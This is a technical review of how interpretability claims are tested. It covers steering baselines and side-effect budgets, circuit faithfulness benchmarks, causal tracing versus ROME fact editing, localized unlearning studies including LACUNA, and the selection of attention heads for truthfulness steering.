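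Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, set a budget for side effects in advance. The study covered seven behaviours in four models, using difference-in-means vectors. For each behaviour, Raj chose a layer on validation prompts and then the strength with the largest effect that stayed within the budget on three benchmarks of general ability. If $\Delta A_k(\alpha)$ is the change in accuracy on benchmark $k$ at strength $\alpha$, and LCB is the lower end of its 95% confidence interval, the rule is

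$$\min_k \mathrm{LCB}_{95}\big[\Delta A_k(\alpha)\big] \ge -\varepsilon,$$

with $\varepsilon$ at 1, 3 or 5 percentage points.

Raj then froze every choice and tested the interventions on new questions. The effects on behaviour carried over well, with a correlation of 0.945 between the two sets, but the safety margins did not always hold. With a budget of 1 point, only 37.5% of the interventions still had their effect and stayed within the budget, compared with 72.7% at 3 points and 76.8% at 5. Some of the failures at 1 point may be noise, because on a benchmark of 1,500 questions, random changes to one answer in twenty are enough to put the lower bound about a point below zero. Still, reporting side effects from the tuning data alone would often have understated them. Interventions that met the budget could also damage abilities outside the three benchmarks.

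### Five baselines

Without a random site for comparison, a researcher may credit the analysis with an effect that editing any site would produce. If editing 16 chosen heads raises truthfulness by 20 points, and editing random sets of 16 heads raises it by 18, the choice of heads contributed only about 2 points. The random sets should match the chosen set in makeup as well as size. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026), for example, used random sets with the same mix of heads and MLP layers as the circuits it tested.

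Steering a model with a random direction of equal size shows how much of an effect comes from simply disturbing the model. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) steered a model towards or away from social events in stories. At one strength, a random direction lowered the measure of such events by 6.6 points. Compared with that result, steering away from social events lowered the measure by a further 17.8 points, and steering towards them raised it by 23.7. Compared with no steering, the drop was 24.4 points and the rise was 17.1, so the choice of baseline changes which effect appears larger. However, the study used only one random direction, and others might have behaved differently.

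Beating random directions is still a low bar. In a space with thousands of dimensions, a random vector is almost perpendicular to any given gradient, so the first-order formula predicts very little effect from it. Vectors of equal length can also disturb a model to very different degrees. Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026), in *SteerCheck*, therefore matched vectors by KL divergence, a measure of how far they shifted the model's next-token probabilities on unrelated prompts. They also built a tougher control out of the same data as the steering vector. If $d_i$ is the difference between the activations of the $i$-th positive and negative example, the control is

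$$v_{\text{control}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\epsilon_i d_i,$$

where each $\epsilon_i$ is randomly 1 or −1. Flipping the signs at random is meant to remove the consistent link to the behaviour while keeping the other properties of the data.

Luo and colleagues tried this on a vector meant to make the open model Qwen3-14B less sycophantic. It moved a logit-based score by 4.23. None of 320 ordinary random directions moved it as far, and 95% of them stayed below 2.35. Of 320 sign-flipped vectors, four exceeded the original and 95% stayed below 4.12. But many of the flipped vectors still resembled the original. A quarter had a cosine similarity above 0.5 with it, and the four that exceeded it were all above 0.8. A narrow margin over this control therefore doesn't show that the original direction had no special effect.

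A mechanistic direction can pass these tests and still be worse than one found by gradient descent, so the claim about directions must also be tested against a learned direction at the same site. Yang and colleagues ran such a comparison with 23 methods on two models, using the same layer for every method that acts at a single site. Learned interventions tended to balance effect and side effects better than steering methods without optimisation.

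Comparing both methods at the same site can be unfair to the learned one, though, if the mechanistic analysis chose the site. In the earlier example with two sites, the natural and trained directions tie at site A, but a vector trained at site B does better. Comparisons should also test the learned intervention at its own best site, which training can help to find. *Joint Localization and Activation Editing for Low-Resource Fine-Tuning* (2025) describes a method that learns the edits and which heads to apply them to at the same time. Gates between 0 and 1 scale the edit at each head, and training pushes them towards zero where the edit isn't needed.

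Prompting is the baseline most relevant to practice, because it requires few resources and no access to the model's activations. If researchers leave it out, the best of several weak methods can look like an advance. Yang and colleagues found that no activation steering method, learned or not, had a stronger effect than their prompting baseline without worse side effects overall. This affects whether the better of mechanistic and learned steering is worth using, but doesn't determine which one is better. Fine-tuning is another serious competitor, and Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Weights to Activations* that studies of steering seldom include it.

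### What circuit scores measure

Much of the evidence in mechanistic interpretability comes from testing whether a circuit reproduces a model's behaviour, not whether anyone can use the circuit to change that behaviour. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) is a two-track benchmark designed to standardise such tests.

The circuit localization track measures how well a method finds the components and connections that matter for a task. The evaluators keep a circuit $C$ intact and replace the activations outside it with activations from a different prompt. Let $m$ be the logit difference between the right answer and the answer to the other prompt. Faithfulness is

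$$f(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(N) - m(\varnothing)},$$

where $N$ is the whole model and $\varnothing$ is the model with everything replaced. A value of 1 means that the circuit prefers the right answer as strongly as the whole model does. To avoid depending on one arbitrary circuit size, MIB combines the results for circuits $C_k$ that contain different fractions $k$ of the model's connections:

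$$\mathrm{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(C_k)\,dk, \qquad \mathrm{CMD} = \int_0^1 \lvert 1 - f(C_k)\rvert\,dk.$$

CPR, the integrated circuit performance ratio, is higher when a method finds components that help with the task. CMD, the integrated circuit-model distance, is lowest when the circuit behaves just like the model, including the model's weaknesses. Random circuits had CMDs of about 0.7, while the best method overall, a version of attribution patching that averages gradients over several points, had CMDs between 0.00 and 0.22. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reported further gains from combining methods and from dropping connections with unstable scores.

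The causal variable localization track tests whether a method can find an intermediate quantity inside an activation. For instance, a model adding 17 and 25 may represent that it has to carry a one. Adding 30 and 47 involves no carrying. If a method has found the part of the activation that represents the carry, copying that part from the second sum into the first should change the answer from 42 to 32. The score is the share of such swaps that produce the predicted answer.

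DAS, the trained search for directions, did best in this track, while SAE features did no better than the ordinary entries of the activation. In one test, the target was the position of the right answer in easy science questions. Averaged over the layers of Llama-3.1-8B, DAS scored 74%, ordinary entries 69% and SAE features 55%, even though Mueller and colleagues also used labelled data to select the entries and features. This is some evidence against the direction claim, but swapping in values from another prompt is a narrower task than steering free text. Neither track checks for damage to other abilities.

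A circuit can also score well because it contains parts the model needs for tasks in general. Li and Subramani extracted circuits for six tasks in five models. Removing a circuit of attention heads and MLP layers generally hurt its own task more than removing a matched random set. But removing another task's circuit reduced accuracy almost as much, with an average difference of 0.7 percentage points under one attribution method and 5.4 under another. Circuits made of single neurons were far more specific to their task, with differences of 27 to 29 points, but far less consistent across prompts. For a typical task, the neurons that recurred in at least half of the prompts made up about 4% of each prompt's circuit, compared with 78% to 89% for heads and MLP layers.

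A high score on one task is therefore weak evidence for the side-effect claim, at least for interventions that remove whole components. Li and Subramani consider their results less relevant to steering, which changes only one direction within an activation.

### When faithfulness prefers the worse circuit

Faithfulness can even be a poor guide to behaviour on the task itself. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, October 2026) reported that standard tests can rate one circuit as more faithful than another of the same size, even though it reproduces the model's behaviour less well. The researchers ran four automatic circuit-search methods on four tasks in small language models. They measured faithfulness by comparing each circuit's output probabilities with the full model's, and usually measured behaviour by counting how often the two gave the same answer on new prompts.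 In both tests, they replaced all activations outside the circuit with activations from other prompts. Depending on the search method, the circuit rated more faithful was behaviourally worse in 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs.

When the faithfulness and behaviour scores disagreed, the gap was usually small, and the circuit rated more faithful scored 1 to 2 points lower on behaviour on average. Some disagreement is expected, because two sets of probabilities can be close and still have different top answers. But the errors could be much larger when the faithfulness test replaced activations outside the circuit with zeros. In an experiment that made controlled changes to a known circuit for comparing years, the circuit rated more faithful by this test scored lower on behaviour in 53% of pairs, by an average of 26 points.

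Geng and colleagues attribute many of these errors to context distortion. Replacing the rest of the network gives the circuit unusual inputs, which may favour a circuit that happens to work well on them. The team selected 100 pairs with persistent errors and made up to 50 attempts per pair to correct the ranking by restoring some of the model's original activations outside the circuits. They succeeded for 96 pairs, which shows that context can cause the error, but not that most restorations would fix it. The behavioural measure is also limited, because a circuit can produce the same answers as the model without computing them in the same way.

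### Is steering the right test?

*Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues, 2026) argues that researchers should judge interpretability by the decisions and interventions it makes possible. It calls work actionable if the findings lead people to do something they would not otherwise have done, for a purpose outside interpretability. It criticises comparing interpretability methods only with each other, and calls for comparisons with prompting and fine-tuning.

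One argument for testing interpretability on practical tasks is that success is evidence that a finding is true and not just an artefact of the analysis. Neel Nanda, whose interpretability team at Google DeepMind now measures its progress on such tasks, argues in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* that objective tasks help researchers avoid fooling themselves. He adds that a true insight may still be useless. An intervention can also succeed through a hidden pathway or at a random site, so success alone doesn't confirm the explanation behind it.

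Orgad and colleagues use "action" to mean much more than steering. Interpretability might also help people choose training data, decide when to trust a model's answer or design new architectures. They cite ReFT as one success because it grew out of interpretability research, so by their standard the field could get credit even when a learned method performs best.

*In Defense of Curiosity* (Bau, 2025) argues for pursuing understanding for its own sake. David Bau, who leads an interpretability lab, compares the field to Venetian glassmaking, which produced lenses for spectacles. Galileo used Venetian glass to build a better telescope. It was valuable for spotting ships, but he then pointed it at the sky without any practical reason. Bau describes three purposes for interpretability that don't depend on producing the best steering vector: it can reveal when a model's output differs from what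 the model internally represents as true, help people learn from AI, and address scientific questions about what thinking is.

*The pragmatic interpretability trap*, a forum post, objects more sharply that if interpretability has to beat methods that ignore a model's internals, the research that survives will be whatever beats them, whether or not it explains anything. Orgad and colleagues accept that exploratory work has value and do not ask every project to be useful immediately. They disagree with Bau mainly about how much weight to give practical results.

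If interventions based on interpretability did worse than learned steering, that would count against whichever of the four claims the experiment tested, even if the analysis had taught researchers a lot about the model. It would not refute interpretability as a whole, because the other uses need their own tests. For example, researchers would have to compare a lie detector that reads a model's activations with one that reads only its answers.

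## Editing and removing facts: does tracing find the right weights?

A language model that completes "The Space Needle is in downtown" with "Seattle" must store that association somewhere in its weights. Someone may want to change a fact like this because it is out of date, or remove one because it is private or dangerous. The site claim seems most likely to hold for these edits, since a researcher could try to find the weights that store the fact and change only those.

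In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) used causal tracing, a form of activation patching, to look for where a model recalls a fact. They then built ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), which rewrites one fact by changing one MLP weight matrix.

### Causal tracing and ROME

Causal tracing runs the model three times on the same prompt. In the first run, the researcher saves every activation. In the second, the researcher adds random noise to the vectors for the subject's tokens, here "Space Needle", so that the model loses information about the subject and probably answers wrongly. In the third, the researcher keeps the same noise but restores the saved activation at one layer and one token position. If the model then answers correctly, the restored activation carried information needed for the right answer.

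Let $P$ be the probability of the right answer in the first run, $P_*$ its probability in the noisy run, and $P_{*,h}$ its probability when the researcher restores activation $h$. Then

$$\text{total effect} = P - P_*, \qquad \text{indirect effect of } h = P_{*,h} - P_*.$$

If the noise cuts the probability of "Seattle" from 0.9 to 0.1, and restoring one activation raises it to 0.5, the indirect effect is 0.4, half of the total effect.

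Meng and colleagues averaged these effects over 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers. The noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the activation at layer 15, at the last token of the subject, recovered 8.7 points. MLP outputs accounted for up to 6.6 points at that token and attention for only 1.6. Activations in the last layers at the end of the prompt also mattered, which is unsurprising because the model produces its answer there.

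Meng and colleagues concluded that middle-layer MLPs retrieve facts about a subject when the model processes the subject's last token, and that attention later copies the information to the end of the prompt. They also conjectured that any of the middle MLPs could store any fact equally well.

ROME treats the second matrix of an MLP, $W$, as a memory that maps keys to values. The key $k$ is the list of neuron activations that the subject produces, and the value $v = Wk$ is what the MLP adds to the residual stream (with vectors written as columns). To move the Space Needle to Paris, ROME needs a key $k_*$ for the Space Needle and a value $v_*$ that leads to "Paris". The new matrix is

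$$\hat W = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}, \qquad \Lambda = \frac{v_* - Wk_*}{(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}k_*},$$

where $C$ records how keys vary and co-vary in a sample of Wikipedia text. Multiplying out gives $\hat W k_* = v_*$, as intended. For any other key $k$, the output changes by $\Lambda\,(k_*^{\top}C^{-1}k)$, which is small when $k$ has little in common with $k_*$. The edit should therefore leave most other subjects alone.

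ROME computes the key by averaging over short texts that end with the subject. It then uses gradient descent to search for a value vector that makes the model answer "Paris" without changing how it completes "Space Needle is a". ROME is another mixture of the two approaches because it uses tracing to suggest where to edit, a theory of MLPs to fix the form of the weight change, and optimisation to supply the content. Good results could come from any of the three.

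Meng and colleagues tested ROME on CounterFact, a dataset of false facts to insert, and the results were good for their time. After an edit, GPT-2 XL gave the new answer a higher probability than the old one on 96.4% of paraphrased prompts. The old answer was still more probable on 75.4% of prompts about similar subjects, where it remained correct. Ordinary fine-tuning of one layer scored 87.9% and 40.4% on the same measures. To check their choice of site, the team also applied ROME at many combinations of layer and token. Edits worked best at the last subject token and generalised best at layer 18, close to where tracing had found the strongest average effect. The team took this as confirmation that tracing had found where the model stores facts.

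### Tracing one fact at a time

The tracing and editing results matched on average across facts. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested whether they also match for individual facts. If tracing shows where a fact is stored, then a fact with a strong trace at layer 17 should be easier to edit at that layer than one with a weak trace there.

They took 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters and 28 layers, could complete correctly. Many had their strongest trace outside layers 4 to 9, where ROME and its successor MEMIT edit successfully. For each fact, the team measured the tracing effect at layers spread across the network and edited the fact at the same layers. If $p$ is the probability of the new answer before the edit and $\hat p$ its probability afterwards, the main measure of success was

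$$\text{rewrite score} = \frac{\hat p - p}{1 - p}.$$

At layer 6, ROME's default in this model, the correlation between tracing effect and rewrite score was −0.13. At most other layers it was close to zero.

Hase and colleagues then used regression to test how much the tracing effect improves predictions of the rewrite score beyond the choice of layer alone. For ROME, the layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in the score, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

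ROME's average score was above 96% at every tested layer except the last, so the 94.7% of variance explained by the choice of layer probably reflects little more than the failure of edits at the last layer. Almost every other edit succeeded, which left little for tracing to explain. But tracing did no better on paraphrased prompts, where success varied more. There, the choice of layer explained only 27.9% of the variance in ROME's success, and tracing added just 2.4 percentage points.

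Inserting a false fact might also be the wrong test, since knowing where a fact is stored could matter more for erasing or strengthening it. Hase and colleagues therefore tried five editing problems, each with four methods: ROME, MEMIT (which spreads its change over several layers), and fine-tuning of either one or five layers with a limit on how much each weight could change.

| Editing problem | Aim of the edit | Variance explained by layer alone, across the four methods | Largest gain from adding tracing |
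|---|---|---|---|
| Error Injection | Make a false answer more likely | 67.7–94.7% | 0.2 points |
| Tracing Reversal | Make the answer from the noisy run more likely | 6.7–75.1% | 1.5 points |
| Fact Erasure | Make the true answer less likely | 64.3–92.5% | 0.3 points |
| Fact Amplification | Make the true answer more likely | 38.3–90.5% | 1.1 points |
| Fact Forcing | Make the true answer more likely when the subject is noisy | 34.5–69.7% | 3.2 points |

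Tracing never added more than 3.2 points. Several of the gains were statistically significant, but they are too small to help anyone choose a layer. The largest gain was still 3.2 points for the 74 facts with traces concentrated in a few layers, so facts being spread across every layer doesn't fully explain the small gains.

This is strong evidence against the claim that tracing a fact reveals the best layer at which to edit it. Using a sweep to find one good layer, then editing every fact there, works better than choosing layers by tracing. Tracing did draw researchers' attention to the subject's last token, where ROME works better on average than at other tokens. Hase and colleagues tested the choice of layer rather than token, using short English prompts and models of up to 6 billion parameters.

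### Storing a fact and overriding it

Fact Forcing is the partial exception. It gives the model the same noisy subject as causal tracing, and the edit must make the model answer correctly despite the noise. With fine-tuning, tracing added 2.7 points for one layer and 3.2 for five, compared with 0.3 for ROME and 0.9 for MEMIT. Hase and colleagues attribute the improvement to the noisy input. The other editing problems vary which answer they target and whether they make it more or less likely, and neither difference mattered much. However, nobody needs to edit a model to answer correctly from a noisy subject in practice, and even for Fact Forcing, always choosing an early-to-middle layer worked better than following the traces.

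The exception suggests that tracing and editing usually address different problems. Tracing measures where restoring information about the subject recovers an answer that noise had removed. An ordinary edit must instead override information the model still has, so a patching score need not predict how well the edit will work.

Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit in one layer can override information that builds up in others. For example, if layers 16 to 20 together favour "Seattle" over "Paris" by 5 logits, an edit at layer 6 that favours "Paris" by 8 would change the answer, even with the contribution of layers 16 to 20 unchanged. Many layers could store the fact, but only some do. This fits Makelov and colleagues' finding that patching can succeed at a layer the model does not normally use for the task.

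If an edit leaves the old fact in the model, another prompt or a little further training might bring it back. That may not matter to someone correcting an outdated fact, but it could defeat the purpose of removing a home address or instructions for making a weapon.

### Removing facts with mechanistic localization

Machine unlearning means removing particular knowledge from a trained model without retraining it from scratch. Most methods fine-tune the model to stop giving certain answers while keeping its other abilities. In *Intrinsic Test of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces*, Hong, Yu and colleagues (2025) found vectors in the weights that encode particular concepts. They showed that existing unlearning methods barely change these vectors and mostly suppress their use while the model runs. Directly ablating the vectors removed the associated knowledge and made the model less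 vulnerable to adversarial attacks. Finding the right weights could therefore matter more for removing a fact than for replacing it.

*Mechanistic Unlearning* (Guo, Syed and colleagues, 2024) is the best evidence for the site claim in this area. The team argued that causal tracing and attribution patching use the wrong criterion, because both score components by their effect on the output and so tend to favour those that extract a fact and turn it into an answer. If an edit disables only that step, the fact remains in the model, and a different question may extract it by another route. The team wanted to intervene earlier, at the MLPs that look up facts about a subject and add them to the residual stream.

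They searched for these fact-lookup MLPs in Gemma-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B. For a dataset of athletes and their sports, they trained linear probes to predict the sport from each layer's activations. The probes' accuracy rose quickly between layers 2 and 7 in Gemma-7B and between layers 2 and 8 in the other two, so they chose the MLPs in those layers. CounterFact has too many possible answers for such probes, so for that dataset they used path patching twice, first to find the components that write the answer to the output, and then to find the MLPs that pass information to those components.

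Guo and colleagues then fine-tuned only the chosen MLPs, using the loss

$$L = \lambda_1 L_{\text{injection}} + \lambda_2 L_{\text{retain}} + \lambda_3 L_{\text{general}},$$

which rewards the new false answer, the right answers to other facts, and good predictions on ordinary text. For comparison, they trained components chosen by causal tracing or attribution patching, random components, random MLPs, all MLPs, and the whole model. The traced, fact-lookup and random selections had equal numbers of trainable parameters.

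On prompts in the same format as the training data, edits to every set of weights worked about equally well. But after the team changed the sports of 16 or 64 athletes, only edits to the fact-lookup weights carried over to multiple-choice questions to any useful degree. On CounterFact, these edits also did better on multiple-choice questions than edits to any other set of weights, including random MLPs.

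A related experiment removed the link between basketball players and their sport without giving the model a new answer. The table shows the share of questions on which the model still answered "basketball" and its accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge.

| Weights trained | Original prompt (lower is better) | Multiple choice (lower is better) | MMLU (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fact-lookup MLPs | 0.2% | 11.0% | 61.3% |
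| Whole model | 0.0% | 19.6% | 59.5% |
| All MLPs | 0.0% | 27.9% | 60.6% |
| Attribution patching | 0.0% | 76.7% | 60.2% |
| Causal tracing | 20.1% | 84.9% | 61.1% |
| Random components | 95.2% | 82.2% | 61.2% |

Training the fact-lookup MLPs works far better than training the components chosen by tracing. Its advantage over training the whole model is 8.6 percentage points on multiple choice and 1.8 on MMLU. A model guessing among four sports would say "basketball" 25% of the time, so training the whole model had already brought the score below chance. Training random components is not a very informative control here, because the model barely forgot the answer to the original prompt. In the editing experiments, Guo and colleagues tuned learning rates for the fact-lookup MLPs, causal tracing and the whole model, but used the causal tracing rate for the random components.

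The team also tried to bring the old facts back by retraining each edited model on the true sports of half the edited athletes and testing it on the other half. If an edit has removed the associations, relearning some shouldn't restore the rest. Retraining recovered up to 63% of the old answers after edits guided by causal tracing, but only about 20% after edits to the fact-lookup MLPs. However, edits to the whole model, all MLPs, random components and random MLPs were competitive with edits to the fact-lookup MLPs on this test. The result is therefore stronger evidence that causal tracing did badly than that the fact-lookup layers have any special advantage. On CounterFact, the old answers did not come back for any choice of weights, so relearning could not separate the methods.

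Linear probes gave similar results. Probes on the early layers could still recover almost all the original sports after edits guided by causal tracing, and they recovered the fewest after fact-lookup edits. This test is not fully independent, because similar probes had helped to select the fact-lookup layers.

### Unlearning when the right weights are known

When a localization method fails, either it missed the right weights or finding them doesn't help. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025) tried to distinguish these explanations in *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?* They used TOFU, a dataset of 4,000 question-answer pairs about invented authors, and made two open models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, forget a tenth of it. Each unit they localized was the output weights of a single MLP neuron.

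They first compared three existing localization methods with choosing neurons at random. Each method picked 10% of the neurons, and the same unlearning procedure then trained those neurons' output weights. Random neurons gave the best results in both models, though one of the three methods came very close in Llama-3.1-8B.

For the main experiment, the team made the location known in advance:

1. They trained the model on the 90% of the facts that it should keep.
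2. They picked a random 10% of the neurons as the target and taught the model the remaining facts by changing only those neurons' output weights.
3. They made the model unlearn those facts by training either the target weights or an equal number of weights from other neurons.

Training the target weights amounts to having a perfect localization method. If location matters, it should clearly beat training the others.

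As with steering, a fair comparison also had to allow for the strength of the intervention. For an answer $y$, extraction strength is

$$\mathrm{ES} = 1 - \frac{k}{|y|},$$

where $k$ is the length of the shortest opening part of the answer that lets the model complete the rest correctly. A high value means that the model needs little help. Lee and colleagues mixed the weights of the original and unlearned models in varying proportions, which gave them a range of unlearning strengths. They plotted retention on the facts to keep against forgetting on the others, and used the area under the curve as their score.

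Across four unlearning methods and two models, the target weights had no clear advantage. With NPO, which treats the unwanted answers as examples of bad replies, the area in Llama-3.1-8B was 0.619 for the target weights and 0.625 for the other weights. With weighted gradient ascent, which directly makes the unwanted answers less likely, the areas were 0.593 and 0.586. The target weights also had no clear advantage when forgetting was compared at the point where each model retained 95% of its general usefulness. All p-values were above 0.3. Five random seeds are too few to rule out a small benefit, but the areas were so close that a large one is unlikely.

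Perhaps the target weights didn't help because the model was trained only on its answers, and many different weight changes could produce the same answers. The team therefore trained the output of every MLP to match its output in the model from step 1, which had never been trained on the unwanted facts. Even then, training weights outside the target reproduced those outputs about as well as training the target weights did. Apparently the model could return to something like its earlier computation without undoing the change that had taught it the facts.

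The setup is artificial because it confines a set of facts to a random tenth of the model's neurons, whereas ordinary training changes all of the model's weights. Lee and colleagues also did not check whether the forgotten facts would return after further training.

### LACUNA

Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) addressed both gaps with *LACUNA*, a testbed released in July 2026. Like Lee and colleagues, they planted knowledge in known weights, but they mixed it with ordinary pretraining text and tested whether it could resurface. They planted personal details of invented people, including email addresses and phone numbers, in OLMo models with 1 and 7 billion parameters.

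They divided 1,200 profiles into six groups and gave each group its own random 5% of the weights, excluding a few parts of the network such as the last two layers. Whenever the model trained on a text about someone in group $g$, they replaced the gradient for each weight $\theta_i$ with

$$m_i^{(g)}\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial \theta_i},$$

where $m_i^{(g)}$ is 1 if the weight belongs to the group and 0 otherwise. Ordinary text could change every weight. Three groups then became the people to forget and three the people to remember. The team had tried giving each group only 1% or 2% of the weights, but the models didn't memorise enough.

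Because they knew where the details were, they could score how precisely an unlearning method changed the right weights. They used AUROC to measure how well signs of deliberate change distinguished the target weights from the rest. To avoid underrating a method, they tried several ways to measure change and reported its highest score.

Current methods had almost no precision. AlphaEdit, a descendant of ROME that edits MLPs in early and middle layers, scored 0.500, which is chance. MemFlex, which uses gradients to decide which modules to change, scored 0.500 or 0.501. SimNPO, a leading method that doesn't attempt localization, scored between 0.512 and 0.516. An oracle that could change only the target weights scored about 0.91.

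These scores test causal tracing only indirectly, because Boglioni and colleagues relied on earlier findings about which layers AlphaEdit should edit instead of tracing their own models. They had also scattered the target weights at random, so no layer or module held much more of the knowledge than another, and a method could hardly have scored well by picking the right ones. However, counting only the weights inside the components that AlphaEdit and MemFlex edited did not improve the scores, so the methods were no more precise within those components.

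Editing the right weights seemed to help with removal. The oracle used a simple method that makes the unwanted answers less likely and the wanted ones more likely. On email addresses, 1.6% of the tokens the smaller model produced after the oracle's edit still matched the answers it was meant to forget, compared with 17.7% for SimNPO, 36.8% for MemFlex and 63.2% for AlphaEdit. But on phone numbers, SimNPO left fewer matches than the oracle in both models. The oracle had a clearer advantage in side effects on the larger model, where SimNPO lowered MMLU accuracy by 25 to 31 points, depending on the type of detail, while the oracle changed it by between −1.5 and +0.7 points.

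To test whether the details could resurface, the team fine-tuned each unlearned model on personal details from a separate set of people. They then queried the models about 100 forgotten people, up to 200 times per person, and counted the people whose details leaked at least once. For email addresses, the oracle leaked least, SimNPO leaked somewhat more, and AlphaEdit and MemFlex leaked a large share. For phone and driver's license numbers, SimNPO resisted the attack as well as the oracle did.

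Boglioni and colleagues don't report testing the oracle's training method on a random set of weights of the same size. The oracle's advantage could therefore come from that method, or from changing only about 15% of the eligible weights, rather than from changing the right 15%. Lee and colleagues made this kind of comparison and found no advantage for the right weights, but they didn't test whether the removed information resurfaced. Applying LACUNA's attack after unlearning in the target weights and, separately, in a random set would show whether correct location makes removal more durable.

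### Where the measures of success differ

Much of the apparent conflict between Guo and colleagues and Lee and colleagues comes from differences in their tests. On prompts in the format used for training, Guo and colleagues also found that the choice of weights made little difference. They found large differences on multiple-choice questions and relearning, neither of which Lee and colleagues used. LACUNA also shows how much results can depend on the measure. For email addresses in the larger model, MemFlex and the oracle had the same share of matching tokens on forgotten answers (1.6%) and on retained ones (100%), and both lost 1.5 points on MMLU. But the probability of the retained answers was 99.9% with the oracle and close to zero with MemFlex, and MemFlex was much more vulnerable to the resurfacing attack.

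When Guo and colleagues tested relearning, random weights did almost as well as the fact-lookup MLPs. This agrees with Lee and colleagues' finding and leaves the multiple-choice results as the main evidence for the chosen site. The two teams also meant different things by the right weights. Guo and colleagues chose an early stage of the computation, before the model turns a fact into an answer. Lee and colleagues compared two random sets of neurons drawn from the whole network, so both sets included early and late layers, and the experiment would not have detected a benefit from intervening early. Their result counts against the idea that unlearning must change the particular weights that learned a fact, but some stages of fact recall may still be better places to intervene than others.

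Location may also matter less than how much the unwanted knowledge overlaps with the model's other knowledge. Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026) tested this in *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*. They trained six small models on Wikipedia, one of them normally. For the other five, they spent part of the training steering what the model learned from biology articles into a small set of weights. The longer they did this, the more distinct the model's activations for biology became from its activations for other topics. They then used three standard methods to make each model unlearn biology. For the same amount of forgetting, the models with the least overlap lost about a quarter as much other knowledge as the normally trained model under two of the methods, and about three quarters as much under the third. The training had also concentrated biology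 in a few weights, so the experiment doesn't fully separate overlap from location. But the unlearning methods caused less damage even though they used no information about where those weights were.

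## Steering through a few attention heads

Truthfulness, refusal and writing style are spread over a whole reply, so they are harder to trace to one place in the model than a fact about the Space Needle. Researchers have still tried to find a few attention heads that control them. These heads support the site claim only if steering them works better than steering random heads.

### Inference-Time Intervention

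Li, Patel and colleagues (2023), in *Inference-Time Intervention*, chose heads with linear probes. They used TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. For every head, they recorded the output at the last token of a question and answer, and trained a probe to tell true answers from false ones. Many probes did no better than chance, while the best reached 83.3% accuracy. The team kept the 48 heads with the most accurate probes. At every token the model wrote, they changed each of these heads' outputs $o_h$ to

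$$o_h + \alpha\,\sigma_h\,\theta_h,$$

where $\theta_h$ is the head's difference-in-means direction, $\sigma_h$ is the standard deviation of its outputs along that direction, and $\alpha$ is the strength.

The main score multiplies the share of truthful answers by the share of informative ones, so a model can't score well by always replying "I have no comment". The method raised this score from 32.5% to 65.1% in Alpaca, a version of LLaMA-7B trained to follow instructions, and from 30.5% to 42.3% in LLaMA-7B itself. Pushing along the probes' own weights gave a score of only 34.8%, so here too the most predictive direction was not the best one for steering.

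Steering every head reached 35.4%, which Li and colleagues took as a reason to select heads. But they did not try 48 random heads, so the gain could have come from steering fewer heads, regardless of which ones. They also tested a learned baseline, fine-tuning all of the model's weights. With only 5% of the questions as training data, fine-tuning scored 36.1%, compared with 43.5% for the intervention and 49.5% for a prompt with worked examples. The fine-tuning also included ordinary web text to limit side effects, and it changed the model's predictions on such text far less than the intervention did. Because the two methods differed in both where they changed the model and their side effects, the comparison is weak evidence on whether a trained vector would have done better at the same heads.

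### Training the best edit at random heads

Wang and Veitch added the comparisons with random heads and a trained edit. In Alpaca, they used probes to choose 16 heads and compared these with 16 random sets of 16 heads. When they steered with difference-in-means vectors, the chosen heads worked clearly better (p = 1.6 × 10⁻⁸), and many random sets had no noticeable effect on truthfulness. However, this comparison favours the probes. If a head's outputs barely differ between true and false answers, its probe will be inaccurate and its difference-in-means vector will be mostly noise, so a bad result could reflect the vector rather than the head.

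To separate the two, Wang and Veitch looked for the best edit that each set of heads allows. They arranged the data into 6,560 pairs for training, each with a question $x$, a truthful answer $y^+$ and a false answer $y^-$. They then minimised the IPO loss, which comes from a method for training models on preferences:

$$\left[\log\frac{\pi(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_0(y^+\mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_0(y^-\mid x)} - \frac{1}{2\tau}\right]^2.$$

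Here $\pi$ gives probabilities under the edited model and $\pi_0$ under the original. The loss makes the truthful answer more likely relative to the false one, up to a margin set by $\tau$.

The edit itself is a rank-1 LoRA on each layer's attention output matrix, rewritten so that it can act through particular heads. If $o$ is the list of all head outputs in a layer, $W_h$ is the part of the output matrix that belongs to head $h$, and $S$ is the set of chosen heads, the edit adds

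$$(a^{\top}o)\sum_{h\in S} W_h\,b_h$$

to the residual stream. Training fits $a$, which sets the strength for each input, and the vectors $b_h$, which set the direction.

At the 16 chosen heads, the trained edit did far better than the difference-in-means vectors, and it balanced truthfulness and informativeness about as well as an edit through all 1,024 heads. But the same training often worked just as well at the random sets, including those where difference-in-means vectors had failed, so this success isn't strong evidence that the 16 heads control truthfulness. Wang and Veitch then trained edits at 24 random single heads. Five of them matched the full edit, and none of the five had an accurate probe.

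A successful edit shows that intervening at a site is sufficient to change the behaviour. It is evidence that the behaviour is located there only if edits elsewhere are less likely to work. If 5 in 24 random heads pass the test, a pass multiplies the odds that a head is the right one by at most 24/5, or about five, even if the right head always passes. Random sets of 16 heads often pass, so a success with a set of that size is almost no evidence of location. Wang and Veitch conclude that a successful edit alone can't support a claim of localization for any behaviour.

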